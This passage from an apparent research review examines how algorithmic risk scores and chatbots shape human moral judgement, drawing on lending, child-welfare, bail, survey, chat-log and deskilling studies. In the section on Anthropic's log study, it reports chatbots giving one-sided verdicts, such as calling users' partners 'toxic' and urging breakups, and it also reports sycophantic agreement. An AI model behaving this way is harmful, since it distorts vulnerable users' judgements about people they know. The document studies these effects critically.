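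Customers could get their money the same day instead of waiting weeks. The bank also reported fewer defaults and higher profits, and it could give work to staff it no longer needed elsewhere. Strich and colleagues give no figures for these gains, but they are plausible. Morse (2024), in *AI Innovation for Credit*, cites a randomized experiment in car lending in which algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human decisions.

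Lower default rates can also benefit customers, because a loan they can't repay harms them. But the software may have turned away more of the people who most needed money. The researchers interviewed only staff, so we can't tell from the interviews whether customers were better off. The interviews also offer little support for Danielsen's suggestion that customers who accept a machine's refusal do so because they feel powerless, since the reports that a "no" from the machine was easier to accept came from employees.

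It is also unclear how much of what disappeared was worth keeping. Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer called Tim, who wants to borrow $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant, Sarah, has known him for years and would once have approved the loan, even though he sometimes overdraws his account and owes money to another bank. Now the software rejects the application. As Danielsen fears, trust and care no longer play a part in the decision, but Tim also no longer has an advantage over a stranger with the same finances.

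Experienced consultants used the time the software saved largely to sell other products, such as savings plans, which may be better evidence of crowding out. The software also alerted them when a customer had applied for a loan at another bank, so that they could call and offer a better deal. They regarded this as good advice, and sometimes it may have been. Vallor hopes that machines will free people for the more human parts of their work, but that depends on what an employer does with the freed time, and this employer seems to have encouraged selling.

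All of this evidence comes from interviews held after the change, and the consultants may remember their old job too fondly. The researchers also did not compare the bank with one where people at head office made every decision by fixed rules. Consultants there might have had much the same complaints, so the losses may come mainly from having no authority, whether or not an AI took it.

### Professionals who can overrule the score

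Child-welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, kept the authority to decide, and a risk score seldom changed their minds. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. A new tool rated each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Randomly chosen teams could see this score only after they had discussed the report and reached a first view.

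The researchers found just two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and worried again about cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because colleagues were already looking into another report about the same child. After seeing a score of 20, the team made sure those colleagues knew about the new allegation.

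More often, the workers explained away scores that conflicted with their own judgement. They suspected that the scores gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, and pointed out that they took no account of the current report. They also found scores in the middle of the range useless. One team closed a case of suspected neglect despite a score of 19. A worker argued that the boy wasn't malnourished, that he had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and that he had eventually made it home from school. According to the crowding-out argument, scores should weaken this kind of attention to a particular person's life.

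The figure of two changes in 207 reports understates the score's influence, because only some of those reports went to teams that could see it. Both changes were also towards intervention. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger trial of the tool, in which workers who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. That could be a small version of the effect Green and Chen found in the laboratory.

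The score may also have influenced workers in ways that a count of changed decisions would miss. Workers never questioned a score that matched their decision. As one put it, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." A matching score can end a discussion early, much as a sycophantic chatbot can. Some workers also tried to guess the score before they looked at it, so they may have had it in mind while they were still discussing the family. In one meeting, workers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision because of the score. That worry could make workers more cautious even if they gave the score no weight themselves.

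#### Judges who cite scores when it suits them

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts about hearings where they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Like the child-welfare workers, these judges did not always follow the score. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tiny amount of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score, accused of a violent offence with a gun that had an extra-large magazine.

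Judges relied on the score more when they were short of time. One described running into court unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the score. Judges also used it to shield themselves from criticism. Another judge admitted citing the score to justify releasing a defendant when the victim wanted him locked up.

Esthappan argues that risk scores give judges more cover for detaining people than for releasing them. A score creates a record that other people can hold against a judge, but mostly when the judge has been lenient. If a judge releases someone with a high score who then hurts somebody, the story may be in the newspaper the next day, whereas nobody finds out if a judge detains someone with a low score who would have been harmless. Concern about risk could therefore outweigh liberty in more decisions, even if no judge comes to value liberty less.

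These interviews are weak evidence that risk scores don't change judges' values. They show that judges feel free to disagree with the scores, but Green and Chen's participants were also free to disagree, and they didn't notice that they had begun to give risk more weight. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges reported that their decisions always or often matched the score's recommendation. This doesn't show whether scores affect judges' values either, since the decisions and scores may match because both are based on the same criminal record.

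### Why the laboratory and the workplace disagree

Part of the explanation is probably that Green and Chen studied lay people, while child-welfare workers and judges are professionals with their own habits and standards. But Green and Chen give reasons to doubt that expertise protects people. Judges show many of the same biases as everyone else. In some studies, drawing attention to possible losses affected financial professionals even more than lay people.

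The conditions in which people worked also differed:

| | Time per case | What they knew | When they saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay people in the experiment | Under 40 seconds | A profile of seven facts | With the profile |
| Child-welfare workers | 12 minutes on average | The family's history, the new report and each other's opinions | After a first decision |
| Judges | Often about five minutes | An arrest report and the lawyers' arguments | At the hearing |

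The experiment's participants had little information besides the score. They also made 30 decisions in a session that lasted about 19 minutes, including the instructions and surveys. The judges fall between the other two groups, and they reported relying on the score most when rushed. This suggests that time and information may matter more than professional training. If so, a council that gives its clerk a score to get through twice as many applications will see a larger effect than one that leaves the workload unchanged.

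The child-welfare workers probably found the score easier to resist because they saw it after reaching their own decision. Deciding first is not enough to prevent influence, since participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues also answered before reading the AI's advice and still moved towards it. But those participants had answered alone, on a slider, whereas the child-welfare workers had argued their case to colleagues and agreed on it, which makes a decision harder to abandon.

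In both the laboratory and child-welfare cases, the score was only advice, so whether a system advises or decides cannot explain why their results differ. It does help explain why the bank's consultants had a different experience. A system that makes the final decision can exclude other values from it without changing what anyone thinks, and a consultant who cares about customers as much as ever can do nothing about it except cheat. Some lenders keep people involved. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes front-desk staff and risk analysts working alongside automated models, and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

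The long-term effect of using risk scores is hard to predict. Green and Chen's participants used the score for minutes, and Eiermann and colleagues recorded the meetings soon after the tool arrived, when some workers still didn't know what the scores meant. With more experience, workers might come to trust the score, or they might learn more of its faults. Esthappan mentions a study of Kentucky in which judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell as support from the court administration faded. If that is typical, a score's influence may depend as much on the people in charge as on how its users think.

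The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Green and Chen used thousands of decisions to estimate how much weight people gave to risk, while Eiermann and colleagues looked for moments when a team openly changed its mind. If workers gradually came to worry more about risk and less about what an investigation does to a family, their first decisions would change, and no transcript would show a reversal. To detect this, researchers could repeat Green and Chen's design in a real agency. Some workers would estimate the risk in a set of reports and others would decide what to do about them, with and without scores. The researchers would run the study when the agency introduces the tool and again a year later.

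Workers might respond differently to newer tools. The Colorado workers could dismiss a score because it was based on old records rather than the report in front of them. Eiermann and colleagues point out that newer AI tools may analyse descriptions of the allegations and the family. A language model given the report could mention the soap and the walk home from school, and still recommend an investigation. Such a tool would include the considerations that Danielsen expects machines to leave out, but workers would then lose their best reason for overruling it.

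## What chat logs and surveys show

A daughter who asks a chatbot about her father does so by choice, unlike a clerk whose council requires a risk score. Surveys and chat logs give some idea of how many people choose to consult AI and how much judgement they hand over. Asking AI for some kind of advice is now common, at least among young people. Repeatedly handing it moral judgements seems to be rare, but chatbots have so many users that a rare habit can still involve millions of people.

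### Advice and moral advice

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information and 33% had used it as a companion.

The 68% figure is weak evidence about moral advice, because it could include someone who once asked which laptop to buy. Narrower questions produce much lower figures. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, use chatbots for "emotional support or advice". *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) gives Pew's figure for American teenagers as 12%.

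Part of the gap may come from differences between countries. In Gallup's survey, 20% of young people in the US, Canada and the UK used AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. But the wording of the question probably matters more, since "emotional support or advice" makes people think of personal problems such as heartbreak rather than practical matters such as choosing a laptop.

Neither wording refers specifically to moral advice. The daughter might not think of asking whether she may break her promise as seeking emotional support, and someone who wants comfort after a break-up may not want to be told who was to blame. People may also not notice that a question is moral. "How do I tell Dad he's moving?" sounds practical, although it assumes that he should move. Researchers would do better to give examples, such as asking a chatbot what you owe a relative or whether you treated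 a friend badly, and ask people how often they had done something similar in the past month.

### Religious people ask more often

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, balancing both samples by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They used the same scale to rate how often they prayed and attended services, and also reported how religious they were.

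One might expect religious people to be warier of such advice. The Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in God's place, and an earlier study found that robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment. But the more religious participants asked chatbots for moral advice more often:

| Correlation with seeking moral advice from AI | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How religious people said they were | 0.21 | 0.27 |
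| How often they prayed and attended services | 0.31 | 0.33 |

These correlations are modest. In the largest, religious practice accounts for only about 11% of the variation in how often people sought moral advice from AI. After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.3 points more advice-seeking, so someone at the top of the religious scale would score about 1.8 points higher than someone at the bottom. The correlations don't measure how many people seek moral advice from AI.

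Of the explanations Zheng and colleagues tested, the strongest was that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. They measured this by averaging how often participants consulted 13 other sources, leaving out religious ones. They estimated that this general habit accounted for about 70% of the link between religious practice and asking AI in the first sample, and about 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over 20% in both.

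Other explanations had less support. Religious people were more likely to think that moral questions have objective answers, which might make the source of an answer matter less, but this belief did not help explain why they asked AI. Open-mindedness about moral issues, deference to authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike each seemed to explain part of the link between religiosity and asking AI when tested alone, but none explained any more of it once the researchers accounted for the general habit of seeking advice and the perceived authority of chatbots.

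The finding about authority is less certain than the finding about asking. People who were more religious were more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities in both samples. But in the second sample, the relationship shrank by more than half after the demographic adjustments and was no longer statistically significant.

The way people use rating scales may also have inflated some of the results. Participants used the same scale to report praying, seeking advice from people and seeking advice from AI, so anyone inclined to choose high numbers would appear to do more of all three. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because participants rated how religious they were on a different scale and the correlation was still there, though weaker.

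Zheng and colleagues think chatbots supplement religious people's other advisers rather than replace them. That fits the finding about general advice-seeking, but researchers would have to follow people over time to show it, because a woman who asks her priest, her sister and a chatbot today may ask only the chatbot in two years. The results also mostly concern American Christians and people without a religion, since each sample included only four Muslims and four Jews.

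### Choosing between a chatbot and an ethicist

People can ask a chatbot for advice without preferring it to a person. Meincke and colleagues found that the preference for a human expert over ChatGPT was weaker among people who had read labelled advice from both. But the researchers acknowledge that they asked the two groups different questions. They asked people who had read no advice which source they would prefer, and people who had read the advice which piece was more useful. Some of the difference may therefore come from the wording, and not from people discovering that the AI's advice was good.

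The effect of the label is clearer, because the groups with and without labels answered the same question about the same advice. Hiding the source lowered the share preferring the human by about 7 percentage points, so people judge advice slightly less favourably when they know it came from an AI.

An earlier pilot, in 2023, included people who give moral advice for a living. In it, 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online judged unlabelled advice from GPT-4 and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column. The researchers had shown GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. When participants had to choose the more useful advice, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference in such a small group.

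According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the result to AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". This is plausible, and it would make the ratings a doubtful measure of quality, because advice close to what most people already think will seem sensible to them whether or not it is right. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that he stopped reading the column after the experiment because he "might as well ask ChatGPT".

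AI advice can be popular even though people prefer human experts, because few people can take their problem to a professor of philosophy. Late at night, the daughter's only alternatives to a chatbot may be waking her aunt or asking nobody.

### What counts as handing over a judgement

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, can examine the conversations themselves. For the study published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical tasks, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked with summaries and did not read the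 conversations.

Two of the scales concern moral reliance:

- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when users hand over moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. Its values could then override theirs.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when users largely hand over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner they are leaving.

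The word "potential" matters because a single conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Claude rated the opportunity for distortion. In an invented example, the daughter's conversations would score roughly as follows on the first scale:

| What the daughter does | Likely rating |
| --- | --- |
| Asks how often men of her father's age break a hip in a fall | None, because the question is factual |
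| Says that promises to parents matter, and the chatbot agrees | None, because she supplied the value herself |
| Asks once whether it was rude to ignore her aunt's message, and the chatbot says it was | Mild |
| Asks over eight messages whether she is selfish, whether she still owes her father what she promised and whether her aunt is right to be angry | Moderate |
| Asks what is right about her father, her marriage, her job and her money, accepts every answer and writes that she trusts the chatbot's judgement more than her own | Severe |

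A single very confident verdict on a major decision can also count as moderate. If she asked "Should I move him?", the conversation could count on both scales, because she would be asking both what is right and what to do. Having the chatbot write to her father would count mainly on the second scale.

The criteria leave out a lot of moral influence. A chatbot that only agrees with values the user has already expressed doesn't count, even though in experiments on personal conflicts, sycophantic replies made people surer that they were in the right. It counts once it adds its own verdicts, for example by calling the user's aunt manipulative. A single question usually rates as mild at most, so the moderate and severe rates measure heavy reliance, not how often people ask for moral advice.

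### How often people do it

Severe cases were rare on both scales, occurring in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations. Severe distortion of facts, such as confirming a user's delusion, was more common than either, at 0.076% of conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 7,883 conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, and 13,172 rated the same way for actions. These are probably all such cases in the main sample, which would put the rates at about 0.5% and 0.9%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because in a separate check the first model wrongly discarded nearly 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential on any of the three distortion scales.

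About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The overall rate was low partly because software made up around 40% of all conversations.

When users handed over value judgements, they most often wanted a verdict on someone's character, usually someone in their own life. In the summaries, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them after hearing only one side. Users seldom objected. One told Claude, in the summary's paraphrase, "you're better at the moral math". When users handed over actions, they most often wanted a complete script, usually for a message to someone close to them. They objected somewhat more often in these cases, which may be because people notice more easily when a message doesn't sound like them than when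 a judgement doesn't reflect their values.

Heavy reliance was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, for instance because of a bereavement or an abusive relationship. But the same model rated both vulnerability and reliance from the same conversation, so a message like "I can't decide anything without you" could raise both ratings.

### A rising trend and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

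The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a release alone would not explain. People talked more about relationships and other personal topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. The kind of user who gives feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer basic errors, for example, fewer people complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback even if nobody relies on Claude more than before. The data can't separate this from a real increase in reliance.

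Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including those in which they handed over value judgements. Approval was well below average where users showed signs, often regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. These low ratings are unsurprising, because regret helped to identify the cases. The high ratings are more worrying, because a company that trained its chatbot to win approval could end up encouraging this kind of reliance. Users might also have approved if the chatbot had asked what mattered to them, but nobody got both kinds of reply to compare.

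### What a conversation leaves out

A chat log records what someone asked and what the chatbot said, but not what the person later believed, so it can show at most that someone seemed to defer. A user might write "you're right, I'll do that", then call her aunt, who talks her out of it. Or she might argue with every reply but adopt the chatbot's view a week later.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 in the sample, but no case in which a user had made a value judgement that was not their own. They warn that this is not evidence that it never happens. The classifier could detect such a case only if the user realised that the judgement wasn't really theirs and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values had shifted would probably not realise it. The researchers also had no confirmed examples on which to test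 this part of the classifier, so it may have missed cases.

The ratings are approximate. In a check of 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Claude gave the same rating as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, always answering "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter a great deal when measuring something rare. If 5 in 10,000 conversations were truly severe, wrongly flagging another 5 in 10,000 would double the reported rate, and a check of 50 conversations could not detect that. Some conversations were plainly misflagged as cases of users treating Claude as an authority, when the users had made Claude call *them* "Master".

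Anthropic was studying conversations with its own product, Claude, and used Claude to rate them. Outsiders cannot check the ratings against the original logs, and Claude may be lenient towards replies similar to its own. However, the results are unflattering to the company, and Sharma and colleagues published their criteria so that others could apply them to different chatbots. They expect the rates to differ between companies because the models and users differ. The conversations are a year old, and most were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may respond differently to the same requests.

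### Small rates and large numbers

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, a figure they consider conservative. At the rates they found for Claude, between 10,000 and 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe delegation of value judgements, and about 500,000 would involve moderate or severe delegation.

These are conversations, not people, and the number of people could be very different. Suppose that everyone has 500 conversations a year and that 0.5% of all conversations are moderate or severe for value judgements. There are two extreme possibilities:

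- *The conversations are spread evenly.* Each user would have two or three a year, and more than 90% of users would have at least one.
- *The conversations are concentrated in a small group.* If members of this group handed over value judgements in half their conversations, they would make up only about 1% of users. For ChatGPT, which according to Zheng and colleagues had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, that would be 9 million people.

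The actual distribution is probably somewhere in between. The difference matters because two or three such conversations a year would hardly deprive anyone of practice at moral judgement, while 250 might. Even if the conversations are spread evenly, they could move many people's opinions slightly in the same direction.

Surveys and logs can also give very different impressions of the same behaviour. Someone who has asked a chatbot for advice once in 300 conversations is counted in Gallup's 68%, but a log would show only one of their conversations as advice. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell how many came from the same person. A study could follow a sample of consenting users for several months and then ask them what they decided and why. This would show how many people rely heavily on chatbots and whether they act on the verdicts they get.

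## Evidence on the loss of skill

People who hand over moral judgements to a chatbot hundreds of times a year might get worse at making them alone. Nobody seems to have tested this yet. Researchers have tested how well doctors, programmers and puzzle-solvers perform without AI after a period of using it, but the results are mixed, and it is unclear how far they apply to moral judgement.

### No direct test yet

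*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers on how digital technology might harm thinking. Of the 584 papers that reported data, only 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. The literature on moral deskilling, which goes back to Vallor's argument that people lose moral skills they don't practise, was mostly conceptual. The only empirical study the review mentions on this topic is a classroom quasi-experiment, which found a modest link between AI and students' development.

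Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for harm, so they would have left out a study in which people's moral reasoning only improved. Their searches ended in August 2025, and some later studies come closer to a direct test.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people judged moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot before judging them again, and everyone returned for a third round two weeks after that. This design could test for deskilling, but the researchers measured how deontological or utilitarian people's answers were, not how well they reasoned. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used immorality ratings, which also don't measure how well people reason.

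Two other results look encouraging, but they are limited as evidence about deskilling. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people discussing moral questions in groups gave reasons for their claims slightly more often when the group included a supportive AI teammate (an average score of 0.86, compared with 0.76 without AI). The AI was present throughout, so this result doesn't show how well they would reason without it afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a meta-analysis, combines two studies in which nursing students whose courses used AI scored half a standard deviation higher on ethical awareness and decision-making. But a course can use AI to give students more practice, while a chatbot that tells the daughter what to do about her father may give her less.

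### Doctors

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using the software on randomly chosen days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before this change, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

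Although the days were chosen at random, the study compared examinations before and after the software arrived, so it was not a randomised test of deskilling. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or other differences between patients could still explain it. Tracking similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped to rule these out. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

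A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again:

| Doctors | What they had to find | Without AI, before | Without AI, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
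| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once people stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive on days without AI rather than forgotten how to find adenomas.

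But the experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on AI enough to lose skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The inexperienced doctors did find more with AI, but by the last phase they had been in the study for well over a year, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss when attention slips.

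Skills may fade more after years of disuse. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. Their situation is closer to that of the German loan consultants who stopped making lending decisions in 2017, although nobody has tested whether those consultants could still make them.

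### People who are still learning

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the kind of skill that experienced doctors already have. In research at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task using a programming library new to them. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, and quizzed everyone after the task. According to Scientific American, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, and had not finished the task significantly faster.

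This experiment assigned people at random, so it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but it covered only a single task and a quiz soon afterwards. Other experiments show that AI does not always impede learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had been able to use an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, however, with 1,222 people in total, those who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they no longer had it.

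How people used the AI may explain the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were largest among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they worked alone. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

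Medical training offers a little more evidence that AI can help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. However, the researchers compared only six doctors, using past records.

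None of these experiments tested moral learning, but their results suggest that a chatbot that explains why a promise to a parent matters could teach its user something, while one that drafts the letter breaking the promise probably would not. The results also fit Lara and Deckers's proposal for an assistant that asks questions.

### Accepting wrong answers

People may also stop checking answers because an AI has already supplied one. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this "cognitive surrender" and reports three experiments on it with 1,372 people. The experiments used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

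In the first experiment, some participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 80% of the time. Participants without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Participants who could consult the AI solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They were more confident overall than those without AI (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

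In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who received neither money nor feedback. Because the experiment always combined the two, it can't show which one helped.

These results show that people often rely on AI too much, but not that this made them worse at solving puzzles. The later experiments offer weak evidence that it didn't, at least within one session. Each included one randomly placed puzzle that participants had to attempt without AI. Without time pressure, money or feedback, they solved it 47% of the time in the second experiment and 42% in the third, close to the 46% among people in the first experiment who never had AI. The comparison is rough, because the experiments had different participants and the puzzle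 sometimes came before participants had used the AI.

### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

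In the first experiment, people who could consult AI declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3% and 44%. AI also made people less accurate and more confident. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with about 28% for people without it, but the average confidence of those with AI was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without.

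Financial incentives for accuracy helped only a little. In the third study, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people with access to AI, this raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same incentives but no AI. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

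Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to suspend judgement, not their capacity to do so. But people may have been just as willing to suspend judgement and only mistaken about how much they knew. Because gains and losses were equal, anyone more than 50% sure could expect to gain money by answering. In the second study, which used the same payments and also measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 on average. Someone with a 74% chance of being right would gain nearly 5 cents on average by answering, but people with AI lost about 6 cents per question because most of their answers were wrong. They were mistaken to trust the AI, but given that trust, it made sense to answer.

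Participants also had more reason to trust the AI than the results suggest. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat it, and newer models often answered most of those questions correctly. The experiments would be better evidence about everyday use if the AI were usually right and people had to work out when it wasn't. The researchers did not test anyone after taking the AI away, so the experiments cannot show whether people who had got used to its answers would find it harder to admit ignorance later.

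### From these skills to moral skill

Finding an adenoma and deciding whether to keep a promise both require noticing something that is easy to overlook. This is a reason to take the Polish result seriously, but AI may affect moral skill differently from skill at finding adenomas.

Feedback is scarcer in ethics than in medicine or puzzles, so people may have less skill to lose by handing over moral decisions. But if they lose some, they are less likely to find out. A doctor whose detection rate falls can see it in the records, while someone whose moral judgement has worsened would probably feel as sure of it as before.

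Another difference is that much moral practice happens away from screens. After the Polish centres introduced AI, the doctors used it in about half of the examinations in the study, but a chatbot is unlikely to handle half of anyone's moral decisions. The daughter usually has no time to consult anything when she decides whether to interrupt her father as he repeats a story, tell her sister how bad the second fall was, or complain about a rude nurse. Lost practice is therefore probably a serious risk only for the few people who bring every quarrel to a chatbot.

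The effect of delegation also depends on whether moral skill is one ability or several. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may erode specific skills, while basic mental abilities seem resistant to change. They point out that training on a mental task mostly improves performance on that task alone. If moral skill is like a basic ability, a year of asking a chatbot may barely affect it. If it is a collection of narrow skills, the daughter could lose one and keep the rest. For example, she might still see at once that a nurse has humiliated her father but no longer know how to give him bad news, because the chatbot always writes those messages.

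*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the similar worry that people will always delegate the same type of task and lose the skill it needs. But it suggests that people who lose technical skills could develop humane ones if they pay attention to their own character and judgement. As with Vallor's care robots, whether this happens probably depends on which tasks the machine takes over.

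Finally, withholding judgement can be a moral skill. If a friend describes a fight with her husband and asks whether he is selfish, a wise reply may be that it is impossible to say after hearing one side. Marcoccia's results are more relevant here than their subject suggests, because chatbots sometimes give verdicts on people they have heard about from only one side. A user who would otherwise have thought "I don't really know why my aunt said that" may end up sure that the aunt is manipulative.

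But people can't always leave a moral question open. The daughter has to accept or refuse the place by Friday, and not deciding would also be a decision. She can still admit that she doesn't know whether she is doing the right thing. Researchers studying suspended judgement in ethics should therefore ask questions on which people are free to withhold a verdict, such as who was to blame for a quarrel.

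### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would recruit people who often ask chatbots for personal advice and randomly assign them, for six months, to a chatbot that gives verdicts, one that only asks questions and supplies facts, or one that declines to discuss moral questions. The researchers would test everyone without AI at the start, monthly during the six months, immediately afterwards, and two months later. The monthly tests would show whether people do worse without AI while they still use it at other times, as the Polish doctors did. The last test would show whether any loss persists.

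Participants could easily cheat by opening another chatbot. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests a way to limit this problem. In this study, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI, then alone again, and the researchers randomly varied the cost of using the AI. In the last phase, people who had chosen to use the AI solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Comparing people by their randomly assigned price avoids this bias. A study of moral advice could likewise make one kind of chatbot free and convenient for each group, then compare the groups as assigned, regardless of what people actually used.

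The tests should cover the different parts of moral skill:

- *Noticing.* Participants read an ordinary document, such as a plan for moving a patient to another ward, and say what they would want to change. Nobody mentions that the patient has not agreed to move. The score is how often people raise such problems unprompted.
- *Weighing.* They judge pairs of new cases that differ in one respect. Some differences matter, such as whether someone made a promise freely, and others don't, such as a person's name. Good judges respond to the first kind, ignore the second and can explain why.
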